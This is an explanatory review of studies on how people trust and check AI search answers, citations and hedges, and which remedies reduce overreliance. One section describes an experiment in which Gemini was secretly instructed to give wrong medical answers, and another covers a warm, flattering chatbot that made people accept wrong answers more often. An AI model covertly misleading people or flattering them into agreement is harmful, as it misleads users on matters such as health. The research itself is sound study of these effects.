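Li and Aral ran the largest experiment on this question, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each read answers to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, which Google was still testing. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

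After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five to get a trust score. They also asked whether people would share the answer with an interested friend.

One group read plain AI answers without links. Another read the same text in the box Google uses for web page extracts, and the researchers told them that AI had not written it. The remaining groups read AI answers with something added.

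| Version | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours showing how certain the claims are | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| One bad link | All links good | −0.02 | −0.01 |
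| Only uncertain claims coloured | Certain and uncertain claims coloured | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| "Few users found this helpful" | "Most users found this helpful" | −0.21 | −0.29 |

People trusted the text slightly less when they thought AI had written it, but the difference may be due to chance. Each person gave nine ratings, and the main analysis treats them as separate opinions, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled people between the groups 500 times, 27% of the shuffles produced a gap this large. The difference in willingness to share did pass this test. Neither group saw a page of search results, so the experiment compares two labels and layouts, not two ways of searching.

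The effect of links is more certain, since a gap that large turned up in only 3% of the shuffles, but it is also small. Links raised trust by 0.09 points, the same as if one reader in eleven gave a rating a full point higher and nobody else changed theirs. This still outweighed the effect of the AI label, so AI answers with links, which is how most search assistants present them, scored slightly higher than the same text presented as ordinary search.

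To test how bad links affect trust, Li and Aral altered one link in some answers so that it was either broken or led to an irrelevant page, depending on the question. Trust hardly changed, even on the first answer people read, where they spent the most time. The results are compatible with a drop of about 0.05 points, half of what links add, but not with a large one. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every source were invented.

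Most readers probably never discovered that the link was broken, because they would have had to click it to find out. People who had links made only 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who had none.

Google introduced faults into two of the nine answers. Its answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". That title should have been a warning, but readers clearly trusted the answer more when it came with the link. Links clearly raised trust on only two of the other eight topics.

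### Lower trust is not better judgement

Colouring the claims lowered trust by more than links raised it. Even if people trust AI too much, a general drop in trust doesn't make their trust better calibrated. Suppose a reader rates their trust in a right answer and a wrong one at 5 out of 7. If a warning lowers both ratings to 4, the reader is less likely to believe either answer and no better at telling them apart.

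Li and Aral marked claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence online and in green when the claim had a valid source. People rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether the colours helped them tell good claims from bad ones. A reader who rejected only the orange claims might have given the same rating as one who saw orange and distrusted the whole answer.

People don't seem to have been more thorough with the coloured answers either, since they spent about five seconds less on each one than on a plain answer. In the SUV experiment, marking doubtful numbers did make people ask again, but there the tool could give them a better answer. Li and Aral's coloured answers had no links to open.

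Li and Aral conclude that marking reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. They can't establish this for high confidence, because nobody saw an answer with only green marks. Trust was much higher with both colours than with orange alone, so green marks alone may well raise trust.

The messages about other users are better evidence that trust can change for bad reasons. The researchers made up the share of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful, choosing a number between 5% and 35% or between 65% and 95%. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low numbers, though the numbers were unrelated to the answer's quality. It was reasonable for readers to consider them, since genuine ratings from other people would be useful. But a company could use the same method to raise trust in its assistant without making its answers more accurate.

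Li and Aral also suggest that people who trust AI more examine its answers less carefully. In their data, each extra point of trust was associated with spending about one second less on a page where people typically spent around 50 seconds. That difference is too small to tell us much about how carefully people read.

### Citations chosen at random

Li and Aral chose the questions, so people may not have cared about the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numbers, and people could hover over one to see a web address.

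The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer, so even the relevant pages were not the answer's source. Some participants instead got random citations, taken from pages found for other people's questions.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so citations beyond the first seem to add little trust.

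Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but after they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Random citations raised trust by 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 for relevant ones.

It is also hard to see how random citations could have lowered trust that much. They looked the same as relevant ones until people moved the mouse over a citation number, which people did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For those answers alone to lower the overall average by 0.27 points, they would need to have scored nearly three points lower than similar answers with relevant citations. But the answers whose random citations people checked had an average trust score of 7.55, so similar answers with relevant citations would have had to score above the top of the scale.

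Ding and colleagues looked for a drop in later ratings, which would suggest that people had discovered one random citation and then distrusted the rest, but they found none. The most likely explanation for the difference between the groups is that the 87 people who got random citations happened to be less trusting than the 110 who got relevant ones. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about random citations in particular, but it does support Li and Aral's finding that people trust an answer more when it has citations, including ones they haven't looked at.

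The people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers didn't decide who would check, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. A person who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source, and a strange web address may then add to the doubt. Difficult questions could also make people less trusting and more likely to check. Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that doubt leads people to check, which fits their theory that people monitor what they don't trust.

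The study's measure overstates checking, since seeing a web address doesn't reveal whether the page supports the answer. Some people may also have moved the mouse over a citation by accident, which is more likely with five citations than with one. In the group with five citations, 58% of people moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those with a single citation.

### Watching people use the links

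Ratings don't explain why people leave citations unopened, so Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants described their thoughts aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

Most participants said that having citations was enough to make an answer credible, especially if it already sounded plausible. One said, "I would not go the extra step and look at the [citation] website". Copilot had given this person the information they needed, and they didn't want to spend more time on it.

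Another participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, did open a citation. The site belonged to an NHS trust, part of Britain's public health service, which the participant took as a sign of reliability. The participant didn't notice that the site offered training in how to talk to people in distress until the interviewer asked what it was about. "Thyme" was part of the training method's name. The participant still thought Copilot's answer was probably right because it seemed logical, but began to wonder whether it was true.

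This shows that someone can open a link without checking the claim. The participant had sensibly looked at the web address and the organisation behind the site, but hadn't checked whether the page mentioned the herb.

Participants did say they would check anything with serious consequences, often by searching Google. Seymour and colleagues question how much this helps, since Copilot also gets its information from a search engine. A second search could return the same mistaken page, but it could also return pages that disagree. The audit of AI Overviews found little overlap between their sources and the ordinary search results, which suggests that such disagreement is common.

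The study helps explain people's reasons, but it can't show how common those reasons are. Seymour and colleagues recruited through their own university, 17 of the 20 participants were women, and the average age was 25. A wrong answer about thyme would have mattered little to any of them. The researchers suggest that students may trust citations because those in academic papers usually support the text, so people outside universities might respond differently. Interviewers asked about sources during the tasks, which probably made participants think about sources more than they would at home.

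An assistant's design could also affect whether users check its references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) tested nine chat systems with 30 questions in July 2025. All nine placed references within the text, and some also listed them in a side panel or below the answer. Seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. Claude gave ten references every time, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

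The researchers then asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from all nine systems, but the students rarely used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of use, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. The students' satisfaction mostly averaged above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were poor.

Ouyang and Narechania see a risk of overreliance here, though they call the study preliminary. Students can judge the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, partly from what they already know. The systems also gave different answers and different numbers of references, so the results can't show which way of displaying references works best. If 12% means 12% of all links, a student would have opened about one link in a typical ChatGPT answer, which is a fair amount of checking.

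### What people click on Google

People open even fewer sources when no researcher has given them a task. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center record it. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

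| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April, so some may have cited different pages from the ones people saw in March. On a phone, Google may also hide the sources until the user asks for more. Even allowing for these problems, people probably still rarely open the sources.

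The low figure is less striking given that people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits even without an overview (right-hand column). Many searches never lead to another website, because people rephrase the query, read what they need on the results page or lose interest. In early 2026, as many as 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to an outside website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, reported in UCLA Anderson Review.

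Pew's data also can't show that overviews cause people to click less. Google tends to show overviews for longer queries and questions, where people may be less likely to want another website anyway. The difference in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of queries and each person's habits, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were redirected to AI Mode, Google's chat version of search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

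The table shows what happened on searches for which Google produced an overview, using the revised results that PPC Land reported in 2026.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without any such click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 40%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the extension was the only difference between them.

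More than half of the searches led to no outside website even with the overview hidden. Out of every 100 searches, the overview stopped people from visiting an outside website in about 19, so the 73 without a click shouldn't all be counted as people relying on AI.

Part of the effect may also come from where the overview appears. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where they push the other results down. A large box of human-written text there might have reduced clicks too. The experiment didn't include one, so it can't separate the effect of the answer from that of its position.

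People gave Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of use, whether or not they saw overviews. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that overviews reduce visits to publishers' sites without making search better for users. That is a fair reading of people's impressions, but someone who saves a minute on each search may not notice the benefit.

### When not checking makes sense

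Few clicks are often taken as proof that people trust AI too much. But a person who doesn't open a source may simply have decided that it isn't worth the time. Checking is worthwhile when

error rate × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

As a made-up example, suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and opening its sources takes two minutes and would reveal half of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cause the user more than 40 minutes' worth of trouble. Getting a film's release date wrong rarely would, but missing a train or taking the wrong dose of a drug often would.

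Poor citations make checking less worthwhile. If users caught only one error in five by opening the sources, checking would make sense only when a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. Audits have found that many cited pages don't support the answer, so a user who has followed a few useless links may reasonably stop checking. A cited page that doesn't mention the claim can still be a warning, but the user then has to search again to find out whether the claim is true.

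People can also check an answer without opening the cited links, by comparing it with what they already know or with the text of the ordinary results, or by asking the question again. And people who do click may not be trying to check anything. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, many of the extra visits probably came from people who were still looking for an answer.

Researchers can't identify overtrust from clicks without knowing whether the answers were right and how much they mattered. Well-calibrated users would open more sources when the assistant was likely to be wrong or when a mistake would be serious. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen recorded the accuracy of the overviews, so their data can't show whether people did this. The SUV experiment is stronger evidence of overreliance because it recorded who received a wrong answer.

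Even so, people seem unlikely to check every answer that needs checking. In Pew's data, about 9% of visits to a page with an overview led to a click on a cited source or an ordinary result. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in late 2024, 51% of those about health produced an overview. Many of those questions were probably trivial, but if more than about 9% of overviews dealt with something that needed a second source, some people must have gone without one, unless they found it another way.

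The stronger criticism is that people treat unopened links as a reason to believe the answer. This is partly reasonable, because links suggest that the assistant searched the web, and models usually make fewer errors when they search. But in the experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, the links were not evidence that the text had been produced in a more accurate way, and readers still rated it higher when it had them. A user who doesn't check an answer because it has citations may be relying on a check that nobody has made.

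### What people say about AI search

In surveys, Americans report much less trust. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults. Only 28% of those who search online said they trusted information from AI assistants, compared with 70% for search engines, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. Of the 19 countries YouGov surveyed, the United States also had the lowest share of people using AI to search, at 48%, compared with 89% in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

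Some people also said they check the answers. Among Americans who search with AI, 22% said they most often click on the links it gives them, and 33% of daily users said the same. Another 16% said they compare the answer with other apps, while 17% said they usually stop once they have the answer. Search Engine Journal's columnist concluded that fears about people no longer visiting websites were exaggerated.

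The 22% can't be compared directly with Pew's 1%, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. The figures also concern different products. People choose to open a chat assistant, often for a question that needs some work, whereas Google shows them an overview whether they want it or not. Some people may still be misleading themselves or the pollsters about checking sources, since it sounds responsible.

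In Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group, about 30% of conversations led to at least one visit to an outside website. This is only a rough estimate of how often people click in a chat, because many people left the group or found ways around the extension, and those who remained had to use the chat for every search, even when they just wanted to reach a particular site. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how often people check answers, but it does suggest that the 1% for AI Overviews shouldn't be applied to chat assistants.

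The low trust in AI assistants may not extend to AI Overviews, which appear on Google's results page. People who say they trust search engines may be counting overviews as part of search. YouGov's figures for assistants and search engines can't show whether people trust overviews as little as assistants or as much as search engines.

Better links may not do much to increase people's trust in AI answers. When YouGov asked people what would most increase their trust in an AI answer, 16% of those who already search with AI chose clear links to sources and 15% chose an answer from an official source. Among those who don't search with AI, 49% said none of the suggested improvements would make a difference.

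Agarwal and Sen could compare what people say with what they do more directly, because they asked participants about trust before recording their searches. In their April 2026 draft, they split people by whether they had rated their trust in AI-generated information at 4 or more out of 5. Hiding the overviews raised clicks by 0.27 per search among the more trusting people and by 0.19 among the less trusting, a difference that could be chance. So people who said they had doubts about AI also visited fewer websites when Google gave them an AI answer. They may have believed the answer despite their doubts, or found it good enough for a question that didn't matter much.

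## Health questions and attempts to make people check

Agnoli and colleagues got an AI Overview from Google for 96% of their health questions. For some questions, the doctors who wrote the marking schemes had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made that claim. Overviews on high-risk questions were also more likely to cite no source (17.6%, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions).

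Researchers have tried coaching, hedged wording and warnings to make people more careful. Hedged wording has some of the best evidence on medical questions, but people who see it still accept about half of the wrong answers.

### An overview made wrong on purpose

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked 261 people one medical question each: whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (stretching the spine) helps with low back pain. According to reviews by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, the answer is yes for melatonin and no for the other two. Participants searched as they liked and then answered yes or no. One group saw ten ordinary links, a second also saw an AI Overview above them, and a third saw the overview plus a chatbot, the copilot.

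Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the overview from real search extracts, but the model had hidden instructions to give the wrong answer when someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question.

| | Links only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Right answer | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
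| Opened at least one page | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened per person (calculated) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The wrong overview cut the share of right answers by 23 percentage points. It can't have caused all the mistakes in its group, because a third of the people who saw only links also answered wrongly. People who saw the overview were about as confident as those who didn't, so most of those it misled probably didn't realize they were wrong.

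Bink and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of pages people opened. But their averages (2.00, 1.88 and 1.62) match the 311 clicks they recorded only if they excluded people who opened no pages. When those people are included, as in the last row of the table, the difference is large.

People who opened a page were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. This isn't good evidence that opening a page helps people avoid errors, because the links group opened the most pages and wasn't shown a wrong overview.

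Accuracy depended even more on the question than on the overview. People answered the melatonin question correctly 89% of the time, the antioxidants question 42% and the traction question 33%. About two thirds of the 85 people asked about melatonin should have been in groups with the rigged overview, but only nine of the 85 answered wrongly, so at most about one in six people in those groups can have followed it. The overview probably misled people mostly on the other two questions, where the false answer was "yes" and the ordinary results also leaned towards yes. Extracts that said only yes were twice as common as extracts that said only no, and they drew 56% of first clicks, compared with 2% for the no extracts. A wrong overview may be most dangerous when the rest of the page seems to agree with it.

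### A copilot that wouldn't answer

The copilot introduced itself as a guide to digital literacy and refused to answer the medical question. It asked people how they would judge a source, or suggested habits such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. It couldn't see people's search queries or results. Of the 92 people, 89 used it, for an average of about five exchanges and three minutes. They nearly always did so before they searched.

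The gap between this group and the one with links alone was 14 points. Bink and colleagues write that the two groups matched, because the gap wasn't statistically significant. It would have passed the usual test, but it failed a stricter one that they had adopted because they were testing four hypotheses. They also didn't compare the copilot directly with the overview alone. The copilot group did 9 points better than the overview group, but with groups this small that could easily be chance, so it's unclear whether the copilot undid any of the overview's damage.

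The assistant was meant to encourage people to open web pages, but it also seems to have become a substitute for doing so, since fewer than half of its users opened one. Many wanted an answer, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another was grateful that it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking".

A single session, for which people earned £1, gives teaching little chance to show a benefit. Someone who learns to compare sources might benefit over hundreds of later searches, which the experiment couldn't measure. It did measure the immediate drawback: people spent three minutes chatting before a search that many then skipped.

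### "I'm not sure, but"

A much simpler approach is to change the first few words of an answer. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions for *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). Three of the four groups saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A" but written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the chatbot's answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone could search the web, and the AI answers had links.

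One group saw the answers unchanged. For the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
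|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 35% | 67% | About 52% | About 60% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | About 91% | About 89% |
| Minutes per question | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The approximate figures are averages of the results for hedged and unhedged answers.

Plain AI answers raised accuracy by 11 points when they were right and lowered it by 32 when they were wrong. On questions like these, the AI would have helped people overall if it had been wrong less than about a quarter of the time. The study made it wrong half the time, which is why the people without it did best. They were also the fastest, whereas the SUV shoppers who used a search engine were not.

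First-person hedges prevented about half of the extra mistakes that wrong answers caused, without making people reject more right answers. Impersonal hedges prevented fewer, and their effect on overall accuracy could be due to chance. But within each group, the difference between hedged and unhedged answers was larger for impersonal hedges. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 56% to 48%.

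This is because people who sometimes read "I'm not sure" accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge (56%, against 67% in the group that never saw a hedge). People who sometimes read impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", also accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers. The first-person wording may have made people warier of the whole system, while the impersonal wording made them doubt only the hedged answer. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this part of the analysis, and some of the pattern may be chance.

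Hedging also lowered acceptance of right answers, from 92% to 89% with the first-person hedge and from 95% to 83% with the impersonal one. Given these losses and the gains on wrong answers, a first-person hedge improves accuracy only when an answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal hedge only when that chance is above about 44%. Most answers from a current assistant are more reliable than that, so it would have to hedge selectively. Kale's finding that models judge their own accuracy less well with search suggests that this will be difficult.

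People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers. This gives companies another reason to hesitate to add hedges. Microsoft, where four of the paper's five authors worked, still includes the hedge in its design guidance, but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and need testing on real users.

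The strength of the wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) reports an experiment on trivia questions in which people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase. Even so, reliance fell far more than it did on the medical questions, where the hedge introduced a full paragraph with links that otherwise read as confidently as before.

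*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews later experiments with other cues. In a 2025 study by Kim and other colleagues, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them accept fewer wrong ones. This is compatible with Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust, since some readers may use links to catch errors while the rest are only reassured by them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer, word highlighting and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some cases, but people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

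The most common remedy, a notice that the assistant can make mistakes, seems to be the weakest. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's standard notice did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. The same notice appears under every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

### A friendlier chatbot

If a doubtful tone makes people more careful, a warm tone might make them less careful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify*, using general knowledge questions rather than health questions. They asked 199 people six difficult questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. Three of the six answers were correct. For half of the participants, the same answers also included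 emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

The odds that people chose the chatbot's wrong answer were roughly twice as high when it was warm as when it was neutral. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large, so people probably agree more with a warm chatbot whatever it tells them. Warmth didn't clearly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This may be because each question had four options, and some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong one.

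How much people checked depended on the person, and the researchers found no sign that warmth changed it. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. When asked afterwards, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, but at most 54 used ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. This mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), in which 11% of users said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by trusting ChatGPT less when more was at stake.

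About 68% of participants opened at least one ordinary website during the experiment, and 41% consulted another AI tool, such as a second chatbot or a search summary. The chatbot had cited only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. People who check evidently prefer sources the chatbot didn't cite, so counting clicks on citations underestimates how much people check. However, participants may have checked more than they would at home, because they had agreed to install a tracker and had a search button in front of them.

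Participants who consulted more AI tools got more answers right, while visits to ordinary websites made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest asking a second AI to verify the first, but their data support this only weakly. Individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so people who use several tools may simply be more accurate in general. The link was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong and a check was needed, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

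People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at outside sources and more likely to accept wrong answers. The strongest predictor of rejecting an answer was believing that the question was hard for the chatbot. But the researchers measured both trust and this belief after people had answered, and someone who has just noticed a chatbot's error will naturally say that the question was hard for it. Individual differences mattered more than tone in whether people checked answers, though the study can't show which differences were the cause.

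Not every pleasant manner is harmful. Blanchard and colleagues list a 2025 quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, who concluded that a polite AI made people less susceptible to its hallucinations.

### When a trusted name gives the answer

Many people will get health advice from a chatbot on the website of their own hospital or insurer. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether people check such a chatbot less than they would check a search engine or their usual sources, but found no study that could answer the question. Most of the relevant experiments used a chatbot not affiliated with an organisation, and most recorded only whether people followed a wrong answer. Few recorded whether people doubted the answer first or tried to check it and failed.

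A trusted name may make people check less, as an NHS web address seems to have done for the student who looked up thyme. An organisation that advertises its chatbot as reliable may also undermine its own disclaimer. But some of this trust would be sensible, since a hospital should know its own opening hours better than an unrelated website.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's own chatbot misled a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible. The ruling doesn't show whether the customer would have checked the answer if the chatbot had no famous name. To test whether a well-known name affects checking, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong answers with and without a hospital's name and record which sources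 they open.

### What each remedy costs

A good remedy would make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones, and it would take little time. No experiment has measured all three for every remedy. The percentages below come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
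| Coaching copilot | 57% → 48%, possibly chance | Not tested | About 3 minutes of chat |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 67% → 52% | 89% → 91%, so no loss | No clear change |
| "It's not clear, but" | 67% → 60%, possibly chance | 89% → 89%, but lower on hedged answers | About 23 seconds more on hedged answers |
| Red numbers for the SUV shoppers | Wrong choices 74% → 47% | Unclear, but more people rechecked them | Longer on the faulty task |
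| Neutral tone instead of a warm one | Lower | Probably lower too | Not reported |
| General warning | No clear change in advice-taking | Not reported separately | Not reported |

The red numbers and the first-person hedge had the best results and required little effort from users, although the design of the SUV experiment favoured the red numbers. The copilot required the most effort and had the weakest results.

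A newer approach is to tell people which claims to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, explains the doubt and suggests what to do. Eighteen people checked answers more efficiently with it than with simple confidence marks, and found the work easier. The idea addresses the weakness of general warnings, but the study was small and had no group that checked unmarked answers, so it can't show how many more errors people would catch than they do now.

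All of these remedies also rest on the assumption that wrong answers are the main danger. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios and had to identify the condition and decide what to do. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual resources. The models were older, including GPT-4o, but a better model wouldn't necessarily close a gap that large, because much of the information the models could provide never reached the people using them.
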